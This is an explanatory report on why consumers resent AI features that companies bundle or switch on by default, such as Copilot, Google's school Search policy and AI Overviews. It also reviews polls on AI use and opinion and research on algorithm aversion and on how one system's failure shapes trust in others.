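People who complained about the price mainly objected to bundling. In January 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to personal subscriptions to Microsoft 365, which includes Word and Excel, and raised the American price from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. Existing subscribers could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. But Australia's competition regulator alleged in a lawsuit that October that Microsoft had hidden the cheaper plan from about 2.7 million customers until they started to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. A better Copilot would have made the new price fairer only for people who use it.

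Objections about creative work come from people with different interests. Actors fear that AI will copy their faces without permission. Publishers say that AI summaries reduce their traffic and advertising income, and the experiment that found a 38% drop in clicks supports their claim about traffic. Readers have even less reason to visit the source site when an overview answers their question perfectly. Other people are tired of seeing AI-generated pictures and videos everywhere. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Snapchat, LinkedIn and YouTube were acting against AI slop that their own tools had helped to create.

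Teachers worry about mistakes in AI Overviews, but also about correct answers, because a pupil who gets the solution straight away doesn't have to work it out.

### Who can say no?

When a company builds AI into an existing product, customers who refuse the AI can lose the product too, as schools learned in November 2026. That August, Google had switched on its Gemini chatbot for many American schoolchildren, having previously limited it to students aged 18 or over. After parents and educators protested, Google announced on 3 November that Gemini, search and other tools would each stay off until a school's administrators turned them on. Ortutay (2026), in *Google will cut off search access for students*, reports that a school that refuses AI altogether will also lose Google Search, because Google has built AI into it. The change takes effect early in 2027, according to a New York Times story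 summarised in Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026).

Google met its critics' demands on the chatbot, but it made schools choose between accepting AI in Search and losing access to Search, which many schools don't consider a real choice. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of "using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI". New York City and Los Angeles, which have the country's largest school districts, had already temporarily banned generative AI in elementary and middle schools. An education technology critic quoted in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) saw a business reason for the decision but no educational one. *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) describes how parents and teachers were left to guess at the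 company's motives.

Google replied that schools were getting "more choice, not less", and that AI Overviews for schools would guide pupils through a problem step by step instead of giving them the answer. If this works, it would address some of teachers' worries about quick answers, but not schools' wish to decide for themselves.

Google's technical reason is weak. Xu and colleagues saw no AI Overview on 86% of the trending searches they ran, so Google's search engine can return results without one. Adults can also click a "Web" filter that shows only links, although they have to choose it after they search and can't make it permanent through an ordinary setting. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) argues that it would be trivially easy for Google to provide a search engine without AI. Google may still have good commercial reasons not to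 provide one.

Website owners have done better than readers because a regulator intervened. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features without leaving ordinary search results. It also told Google to credit its sources more clearly and not to penalise sites that opt out. *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Google had nine months to comply in full and planned to test an opt-out setting on a few British sites before offering it worldwide. Google was rolling out the setting by 1 August, according to *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026).

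A publisher that opts out alone risks losing its link while Google still shows an overview on the same subject, written from competitors' pages. Publishers would have more power if many opted out together, or threatened to, because the overviews would then have fewer good sources. The regulator said it wanted to give publishers more bargaining power, and the option could do that even if few ever use it.

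Some smaller companies offer an off switch for AI that Google won't. In February 2026, Mozilla added a single setting to its Firefox browser that blocks all its AI features, including future ones. The search engine DuckDuckGo also lets people turn off its AI answers. These options show that people can use a browser or a search engine perfectly well without AI. But both companies compete with Google and gain from being different, so Google might still lose something by offering a switch.

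### Why companies switch features on

Companies have some fair reasons to turn on a new feature for everyone. Many people never look through their settings, so they would miss something they might like. Companies also learn from how people use a feature. Microsoft said it wanted to learn from Recall's preview what customers found useful in real situations. Some features also need many participants, as Meta's did.

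Companies also have less flattering reasons to add AI features. A company that has spent billions on AI wants to report large numbers of users. A pupil who grows up with one company's assistant may keep using it as an adult. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, accused Google of seeking "lifetime brand loyalty" in schools.

The default setting often affects how many people have a feature on more than their preferences do. Suppose that 20 out of 100 users want a feature, 20 dislike it and 60 don't care, and that half of those with a preference find the setting. If the feature starts off, ten people will turn it on. If it starts on, ten will turn it off and 90 will still have it running. The company could then announce a 90% adoption rate, although only 20% of users wanted the feature.

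A neutral approach is to require people to choose. During device setup, the company can explain the feature in two sentences and offer "on" and "off" buttons of the same size. This takes a few seconds and works for features that concern only the person choosing. It wouldn't have settled the dispute over Instagram photos by itself, because Meta would have had to ask the person in the image, not only the person making it.

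### How much do the protests prove?

Four hundred angry replies on X are few compared with the more than one billion devices that run Windows. The people who follow the head of Windows on social media are also unusual, because many are developers or enthusiasts who notice small changes and have strong views about them. Davuluri hinted at this when he wrote that the company's product feedback and the comments it gets directly "don't always match". But he gave no figures, and he had an obvious interest in believing that the critics were a minority.

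People who stay silent aren't necessarily content. In the imaginary group of 100, ten people dislike the feature but never find the setting. The company would count them as users, along with the ten who want the feature but wouldn't have looked for it. Enthusiasts may also notice problems before others run into them, and friends and relatives often ask them which computer to buy.

For some objections, the number of complaints isn't very important. If a stranger uses an AI tool to make pictures of someone without their consent, that person has a grievance even if everyone else on Instagram loves the tool. The few investigators who complained about Google Earth knew how satellite fakes spread, and AFP's tests confirmed their concerns within a day, so a survey of ordinary users would have added little.

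A withdrawal is poor evidence about demand, because companies also withdraw popular features that could bring lawsuits or damage their reputation. Meta's feature was available for three days and Google's for about one, which was too short to learn whether people would have kept using them. A withdrawal may also be only a delay, as it was with Recall, and Google has left itself free to bring back its image button.

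It is just as hard to infer demand from a feature that a company keeps. AI Overviews reach a very large audience, but Google puts them at the top of the page and offers no permanent way to remove them, so people may read them because they want them or only because they are there.

A company could measure demand by giving new users a clear choice, with neither option selected in advance, and counting how many still had the feature on a month later. It could also turn the feature on for a random half of users, tell everyone how to change the setting, and compare how many in each half changed it. If far more people switched the feature off than on, the company would know the feature was unwelcome. Microsoft must have some idea of how often people clicked the eight commands it removed from File Explorer, but it doesn't seem to have published the numbers.

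## How do people's opinions of AI compare with their use of it?

Polls of representative samples can show what most people think, unlike a few hundred angry replies to the head of Windows. In the United States, polls show that use of AI has grown quickly while opinion of it has stayed negative or got worse. About half of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from a third in 2024. In June 2026, about half said that AI made them more concerned than excited.

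### When opinion turned

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the longest series of polls. It asks US adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results back to 2021.

| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
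|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question began with an explanation of what AI programs do, so that row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The small changes since 2023 could be due to chance, because the 2026 poll of 3,488 people had a margin of error of 1.8 points.

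Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the following summer. Google didn't bring AI Overviews to everyone in the United States until May 2024, and Apple's notification summaries came later that year, so neither can have caused the rise. They may have kept concern from falling afterwards.

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share choosing "more harm" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Opinion improved between 2023 and 2025, even as AI Overviews recommended glue on pizza and Apple's summaries invented BBC headlines, then worsened again. The share choosing "more harm" rose most among adults under 30, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

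Two other polls found that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 63% in a Pew poll from February 2026 and 64% in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The agreement is reassuring, but the questions were not identical, so the one-point difference is not evidence of a trend. Park's *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (2026) reports that worry about AI's speed has grown in Pew's own data.

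How far negative views of AI outnumber positive ones depends heavily on the wording of the question. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in every one. But only 9% gave a positive answer in the Pew and Gallup polls, partly because both offered a middle option. In November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 adults whether AI would make American society better or worse over 20 years, without letting them answer "both"; 37% chose better and 54% chose worse (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Many people who tell Pew that they are equally concerned and excited would probably lean towards optimism if they had to choose.

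### Other countries

Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average share who said yes rose from 39% in 2022, before ChatGPT, to 52% in 2023, and has barely moved since. The set of countries changes from year to year, so small differences mean little, but the jump came at about the same time as Pew's, which makes a purely American cause unlikely. The timing also suggests that ChatGPT's arrival and the public argument that followed worried people more than any particular feature on their phones.

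Despite this nervousness, the share of people in the same Ipsos surveys who thought the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that people in Asia and Latin America are the most favourable, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to be nervous. Britain is among the more pessimistic countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons were nervous about AI products in the 2026 survey, against an average of 50%, and only 29% were excited.

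Regions that are more hopeful about AI also use chatbots more. In an Ipsos poll commissioned by Google, 74% of people in emerging markets used a chatbot in 2025, compared with 63% in the Asia-Pacific region, 57% in Europe and 40% in the United States. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) charts the growth in use since 2023. Google sells a chatbot and has an interest in high numbers, and polls in poorer countries can easily miss people who are rarely online. The pattern also isn't consistent, since Europeans are nervous about AI but use chatbots more than Americans do.

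### What people say worries them

Jobs come up more than any other topic. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Only 6% expected an increase, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Pew, which asks about the next 20 years, found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

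Other polls covered different fears. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey on what AI may do to relationships, purpose and thinking. For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew asked 5,119 adults about subjects including privacy and trust in companies. In March, Quinnipiac University polled people on trust in AI's answers and the building of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI models. Texas Scorecard reports the figures in *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*.

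| View | Share of US adults | Poll (all 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs within ten years | 79% | Gallup |
| AI is trustworthy hardly ever or only some of the time | 76% | Quinnipiac |
| AI will make personal information less secure | 71% | Pew |
| AI will weaken bonds between people | 69% | Elon |
| Would oppose an AI data centre in their community | 65% | Quinnipiac |
| AI will undermine our sense of purpose | 64% | Elon |
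| Not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | About 60% | Pew |
| Not confident that people will keep thinking critically | 55% | Elon |

Each of these percentages comes from a separate question, so they don't show which reasons for disliking AI matter most to people. A person can agree with all eight statements while caring about only one. The 76% who rarely trust AI is the closest figure to a complaint about product quality, but many people distrust a chatbot's answers without resenting it.

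People also worry about AI's effect on children's education. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a growing number of Americans think AI does more harm than good in education and daily life, and Park found that young adults were driving a rise in concern about education and the environment. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people in battleground congressional districts disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence over lawmakers.

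Of these polls, only Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) listed product quality alongside other reasons, and it asked why people don't use chatbots, not why they dislike AI. It gave non-users five possible reasons, and six in ten called lack of interest a major one. Privacy and accuracy came next, ahead of not knowing how to use a chatbot, which fewer than a third called a major reason, and fear of being judged. Poor quality therefore matters, but less than lack of interest. The list didn't include companies repeatedly adding AI to people's software, so we don't know how that reason would have ranked.

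Another Gallup result fits badly with the idea that poor products explain the public's mood about AI. Americans think slightly better of AI's abilities than they did in 2023, but their attitude toward it has not become more positive. They still think it does worse than people at every task Gallup has asked about since 2023, though fewer now think so. The share who say it drives a car worse than a person fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2026, and the share who say it gives worse medical advice fell by five.

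### The votes on data centres

Americans acted on their dislike of AI most clearly by voting against data centres, for reasons unrelated to chatbots' mistakes. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were concerned about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

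Polls had shown similar results since spring. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 72% of those opposed to a local data centre cited electricity costs as a reason and 64% cited water. Opposition to data centres is also less partisan than other views on AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Ipsos found that Republicans are friendlier to data centres than Democrats are, but are still more likely to oppose building them than to support it.

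The votes on data centres are a poor measure of what people think of AI in general. Residents often fight large buildings of any kind, and a data centre may also raise a town's electricity prices. The measures reached the ballot in places where people had already organised against a project, so the results don't represent the whole country. A local vote also lets people reject a project directly, whereas someone who hates the AI Overview at the top of every search can't vote to remove it, and someone who fears for their job in ten years has nothing obvious to vote on. The results show that people act when the burden is local and they have a direct way to refuse it, but not that electricity bothers them more than unemployment does.

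### How many people use AI, and how often

Estimates of use vary with the question. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 49% of US adults used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. In March, a survey by Ipsos (2026) for Epoch AI found that about 50% had used an AI service in the past week. Elon University put past-week use at 65% in May. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% have used one of the big AI tools at some point, compared with 50% in late 2024. That survey didn't recruit its sample at random, and its figure includes people who tried a chatbot only once.

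Use has grown similarly in other countries. Across Argentina, Britain, Denmark, France, Japan and the United States, weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% in the year to 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*.

How often people use AI is harder to establish. In Pew's survey, 24% of adults said they used chatbots at least daily. Ipsos asked people who had used AI in the past week how many days they had used it, and 16% said six or seven, which is about 8% of all adults. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, but people who think of themselves as daily users probably also skip more days than they realise. Most use was also light, with 62% of users giving AI only one or two quick tasks even on the day they used it most.

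Epoch AI and Ipsos started a monthly survey in October. Its questions differ from those asked in March, and Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that the changes may affect the answers, so the two sets of results can't be treated as a single trend.

### Chosen use and default exposure

Some people use AI without choosing to, for example when they search for a train time and get an AI Overview. Ipsos is unusual in separating this from deliberate use, such as opening ChatGPT. It asked people who had used Gemini, Copilot or Meta AI in the past week how they had reached the tool, and let them give more than one answer.

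| | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who used it in the past week | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| Of those: opened its own site or app to chat | 39% | 42% | 21% |
| Of those: used it inside another product | 32% | 61% | 55% |
| Of those: saw an AI answer while searching | 47% | 23% | 40% |

About 8% of adults went to Gemini on purpose to chat with it, about 5% went to Copilot and under 2% went to Meta AI (the first row multiplied by the second). ChatGPT reached 31% of adults, most of whom presumably sought it out, since OpenAI doesn't own a search engine or an office suite of comparable size to put it in. The percentages in the lower rows come from samples of only 132 to 264 people, so each could be off by six to nine points.

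The middle row mixes deliberate and accidental use. Someone who clicks the Copilot button in Word to shorten a letter has chosen to use AI, even if they never asked Microsoft to add the button. But someone who presses a Meta AI icon in WhatsApp by accident might also count as a user.

Surveys of "AI use" also miss most exposure to AI features that are on by default. Pew found that 60% of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots. In the Ipsos survey, only about 10% of adults (47% of 21%) reported seeing a Google summary as a way they had used Gemini that week. Some of the difference arises because Pew asked whether people ever read summaries, while Ipsos asked about one week. But many people evidently don't think of reading a summary as using Gemini, or as using AI. A company can therefore count people as users who would tell a pollster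 that they never use AI.

Fewer figures exist for AI in phones. Apple doesn't seem to publish how many iPhone owners leave notification summaries on, so the number of people who want them is unknown.

### Who pays

Few people pay for AI themselves. In the Ipsos survey, 5% of adults said they paid for a subscription with Copilot, 4% for ChatGPT, 3% for Gemini and about 1% each for Claude and Grok. Some pay for more than one, so the total is between 5% and roughly 15%. Card records give a lower figure. Consumer Edge's *AI Goes Mainstream as Adoption Doubles Yet the Income Spread Widens* found that between 2.4% and 3.7% of consumers earning up to $150,000 bought an AI subscription in the first quarter of 2026, as did about 5% of those earning more. Those shares had roughly doubled in a year.

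Bundles probably explain part of the gap. Ipsos counted Copilot subscriptions that came with Microsoft 365, and a customer who has paid for Word for years may now be paying for Copilot without having wanted it. More than half of Copilot subscribers didn't know whether they were billed monthly or annually, although many had it through an employer and would have no reason to know.

Bundling Copilot has been less effective at getting people to use it than offering ChatGPT for free. About 15% of adults had a Copilot subscription, two-thirds of them through an employer or school, but only 11% had used Copilot in the past week, so at least roughly a quarter of subscribers had not used it that week. 31% had used ChatGPT, though only 7% had a subscription.

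### The word "AI" on the box

In June 2026, news sites reported that 60% of American consumers found "AI" in brands' messages off-putting, a figure from a WordPress VIP report. TechCrunch covered the report on 16 June, and other outlets repeated the figure from TechCrunch, including Spider's Web in the Polish article *Ludzie mają dość. Nowe badanie to lektura obowiązkowa producentów elektroniki* (2026). The survey had 2,000 respondents, but 800 were decision-makers at large companies, so the consumer result is based on 1,200 people.

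WordPress VIP sells an enterprise version of the WordPress publishing platform (MediaPost, *Booed Off Stage*, 2026), so it has a reason to publicise findings about how much people value trustworthy websites. The larger weakness of its survey is that people were describing their own reactions. In it, 86% said they didn't fully trust AI's answers and preferred to check the sources. Yet The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4% of people who get news from chatbots regularly click through to the original source. These are different groups, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that 60% of shoppers would put a product back on the shelf.

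An experiment can measure the effect of mentioning AI better than asking people about it can, because participants don't need to know what influenced them. In *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology in product and service descriptions on purchase intentions*, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed groups of American adults product descriptions that differed only in whether they mentioned AI. People who read that a television used AI were less willing to buy it. The researchers attributed this to lower emotional trust, and found a stronger effect for products where a failure would be costly or dangerous.

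Only the label changed, so a worse product can't explain the result. But the result depends on what people say they would buy, and someone choosing a real television also looks at the price and the picture. A retailer could test this properly by selling the same model under two descriptions and comparing sales.

The iPhone buyers' lawsuit offers a hint of the opposite. Their expert's survey described the missing feature as an "AI Enhanced Siri", and respondents still valued a phone 5.5% more for having it. The expert was working for the buyers, and the survey measured the label and the new abilities together. But the two results are compatible, because shoppers learn nothing about what a television does from the label "AI-powered" and have only the word's associations to go on. An assistant that can find Mom's flight also has a clear use, which may offset those associations.

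### Why use and dislike can rise together

The simplest explanation, which NORC's data partly support, is that some people use AI and different people dislike it. In November 2025, 66% of daily users expected AI to make society better, compared with 50% of weekly users, 30% of occasional users and 19% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether using AI makes people like it or whether people who like it use it more.

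Many people both use AI and expect it to do harm, so the gap between use and opinion can't be explained only by users and critics being different people. In Elon's survey, 65% of adults had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week, and 69% thought AI would weaken human bonds. Even if everyone who hadn't used one that week held this view, at least 34% of adults must have both used one and expected this harm, which is more than half of that week's users. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, but they are also the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

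The trend also fits poorly with the idea that using AI reliably turns sceptics into enthusiasts, because opinion should then have improved as use spread. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose by 16 percentage points in Pew's surveys, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 11% to 9%, so many of the new users seem to have kept their doubts.

People may like the AI they chose and dislike the AI that companies imposed on them, which fits the popularity of ChatGPT and the anger over Copilot buttons. None of these surveys tested this directly by asking the same people to rate a chatbot they chose, an AI feature they didn't choose and AI as a whole. But when Pew asked Americans what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, the most common answer was chatbots. If they are also thinking of chatbots when they tell pollsters that AI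 worries them, unwanted Copilot buttons can't explain much of the worry.

Pressure at work explains some use. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) cites a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, which found that half of employed Americans use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year and 13% use it daily. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that people do a larger share of their AI use at work when their employer provides the tool, but this could reflect convenience as easily as pressure. In the Ipsos survey, half of those who used AI for work did so only with a free service or their own subscription, and 46% of employed users used it mostly for personal purposes. Elon found that 49% of adults without a job use AI every week, though they have no employer requiring it.

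Pressure can also come from competitors. A freelance translator might start using AI because rivals who use it deliver in half the time. If the work gets easier but rates fall, the translator could find the tool useful and still wish nobody had invented it. Students may be in a similar position. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%, which could be a reason both to learn to use AI and to resent it.

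The translator's case also illustrates the best-supported explanation, that people judge AI's effects on themselves differently from its effects on society. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good. The gap was smaller for their own lives, at 31% and 23%. People were more positive about the present. About six in ten chatbot users, or 30% of all adults, said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found similarly mixed views in September. Americans were hopeful about AI's contribution to science, worried about jobs, and more inclined to slow AI down than to stop it.

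Users also have mixed feelings about their own use of AI. In Elon's survey, 51% of users said they felt lazy at least some of the time when they used AI, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on it for answers. These concerns are about their own habits rather than product failures, and they would be less tempted to rely on AI if it worked less well.

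## Does a disappointing product change what people think of AI in general?

Someone whose iPhone wrongly reports an arrest in a notification summary may come to distrust such summaries, Apple, other companies' AI products or AI as a whole. The claim that bad features damage AI's reputation concerns the last two, which extend beyond the product and its maker.

The claim that a disappointing product changes what someone thinks of AI is about cause and effect, so it compares their opinion now with the opinion they would have had otherwise. It could be true of someone who likes AI more than they did a year ago, if a better phone would have made them like it even more. "Otherwise" can mean that the feature worked, that it never existed, or that a person made the same mistake instead of the AI. Researchers have used all three comparisons, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their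 results.

### Promise and performance

The marketing scholar Richard Oliver proposed the classic account of disappointment in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). In his model, satisfaction depends on what customers expected and on "disconfirmation", the gap between what they expected and what they got. Satisfaction then affects their attitudes and whether they intend to buy again. A two-stage field study of flu vaccination supported the model among both vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

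Suppose Ana and Ben use the same phone assistant, which completes seven out of ten requests. Ana's sister warned her to expect about five, while Ben saw a commercial and expects nine. Ana is pleasantly surprised, and Ben feels cheated.

A simple formula for the model is S = aE + b(P − E), where S is satisfaction, E is expectation and P is performance. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, Ana's satisfaction is 4.5 and Ben's is 2.5. A bigger promise raises satisfaction through the first term, perhaps because hopeful customers judge generously, and lowers it through the second. Overselling backfires only if b is larger than a. If people barely notice the shortfall, the commercial may leave them happier than an honest description would have.

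In a later laboratory experiment, *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* found that perceived performance also affects satisfaction directly, so a company can't make people happy with a bad product just by promising little. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* describes a related weakness of the original model. A customer who expects something bad and gets it has had their expectations met, but is unlikely to be satisfied. People who have learned to expect mistakes from AI Overviews may therefore stop being disappointed by them without starting to like them.

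Oliver's model explains why Ben is unhappy with his assistant, but it doesn't cover whether he will think less of other companies' assistants. That depends on whether he treats his own as evidence about them.

### Giving up on a forecaster that makes mistakes

People can judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than their own. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies using simple statistical models, well before today's chatbots.

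In the first study, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the correct answers, another made 15 forecasts and saw the answers, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast that was close enough.

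People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it outperform their own forecasts. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers varied). People who saw only their own mistakes lost less confidence in themselves (2.70 against 2.47), and that drop could have been due to chance.

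The model was the better choice because its forecasts earned an average bonus of $1.78, while people's own forecasts would have earned them $1.38. But the maximum bonus was $10, so the model still missed the target on about eight forecasts in ten, and anyone who watched it mostly saw it fail.

The researchers repeated the test with a task on which the model did far better, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts were still less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen it perform, but the effect was smaller. The published test statistics imply that the correlation (0 is no relationship, 1 a perfect one) between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model was 0.38 in the first study, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies, which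 had 410 and 1,036 participants. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and the correlation was 0.23, so people weren't only defending their own judgement.

This is good evidence that visible mistakes can make people avoid a useful system. But the participants were judging the model they had just watched, within a single session, and nobody asked them whether they now trusted other models less.

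### Holding one system's failure against another

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied whether people generalize from one algorithm's mistake to other algorithms, using 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care had fallen from 56 hours to 32 because of a miscalculation. The article attributed the mistake to an algorithm for half the participants and to a person for the other half. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to make miscalculations in Kentucky.

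The average rating was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. The difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, known as Cohen's d, was 0.36, which means that a randomly chosen rating of the algorithm would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the person about 60% of the time. Across the main studies, d ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.65. The effect also appeared among people who worked or had trained in technology, and it did not vary with scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge.

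Longoni and colleagues think people see AI systems as more alike than they see humans. In one study, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people doing the same job (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7). The researchers then tried to make participants less likely to judge one system by another. Some participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, so the algorithms had little in common. In a separate study, some read that a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help.

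| What participants read | Expected errors from another AI system (1–7) | Expected errors from another person (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits, no extra information | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a note that the systems or people differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, AI decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, a person makes the final decision with AI's help | 4.30 | 4.60 |

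Either piece of information removed the gap. This suggests that the participants weren't simply hostile to algorithms, since a note about contractors should not have changed that.

However, Longoni and colleagues compared a failing algorithm with a failing person, and had no control group that read about neither. People who hadn't read about the failure in Arkansas might also have rated Kentucky's algorithm 5.3. In that case, the article would not have lowered the rating, and the gap would show only that people forgive other people more readily than algorithms. The two systems also did the same job in different states, and generalizing from one benefits calculator to another is a much smaller leap than concluding from a garbled headline that AI is bad for society.

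Another theory suggests that AI's failures on tasks humans find easy should do the most damage. A paper abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) argues that people judge AI by what humans find hard, so they conclude too much from its failures on easy tasks and its successes on difficult ones. Laboratory experiments supported this. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users also drew strong conclusions from differences between equally uninformative answers.

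If people judge AI by how hard a task would be for a human, a search result that recommends putting glue on pizza should badly hurt AI's reputation, because a child knows better. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis should improve that reputation more than is warranted. Which effect is larger would depend on what a person hears about, and many people see far more search results than news about mathematics.

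### Who gets the blame?

Blame may also stay with the company. In another study of 299 people, Longoni and colleagues described the same benefits failure as the fault of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants expected failure more from another algorithm than from another brand (5.14 against 4.21), and they attributed the brand's failure mostly to human decisions. Someone who thinks Siri was late because Apple's managers promised too much may therefore blame Apple rather than AI.

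Longoni and colleagues also cite contrary evidence that people punish a brand less when its algorithm causes harm than when an employee does, because they hold the algorithm less responsible. Apple might therefore escape some of the blame for a false headline, but the research doesn't show that this blame shifts to AI in general.

A scandal at one company sometimes hurts the reputation of others. Longoni and colleagues describe a scandal over Burger King's meat that also lowered people's opinion of Wendy's. This is more likely when the company at fault is typical of its category. For most Americans the typical AI product is a chatbot, so a famous mistake by ChatGPT may damage AI's reputation more than a bad summary on a lock screen, which some people don't think of as AI.

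### Trust that survives mistakes

People don't start out distrusting machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. They note that the popular belief in the opposite, algorithm aversion, has led companies to present algorithmic advice as though it came entirely from people. The two findings can both hold, because in the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, aversion appeared only after people had watched the model fail. People who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in themselves.

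In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users can rephrase a question or edit the answer, but iPhone owners can't correct a notification summary. The same error rate may therefore annoy people more in a feature that runs automatically than in a tool they direct.

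Trust in chatbots can start high and then depend on how often they are right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had people take advice over repeated turns from assistants that were always right, right half the time or never right. In one of the experiments, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% against 65%), and a good record raised trust in the AI more than in the human. The paper warns that outside the laboratory people often don't find out whether advice was right, and may then rely on AI too much. That also limits disappointment, because a reader who believes a false headline and never learns the truth has no reason to think less of the phone that showed it.

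*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a small study of cybersecurity advice, found that trust in a deliberately bad chatbot rose and fell with each answer. The order of the tasks made no apparent difference, so a bad answer didn't reliably reduce trust in the next one. However, one participant stopped trusting the chatbot completely after opening the wrong application and getting stuck. In the pilot, people who couldn't follow the chatbot's first instructions distrusted it for the rest of the session.

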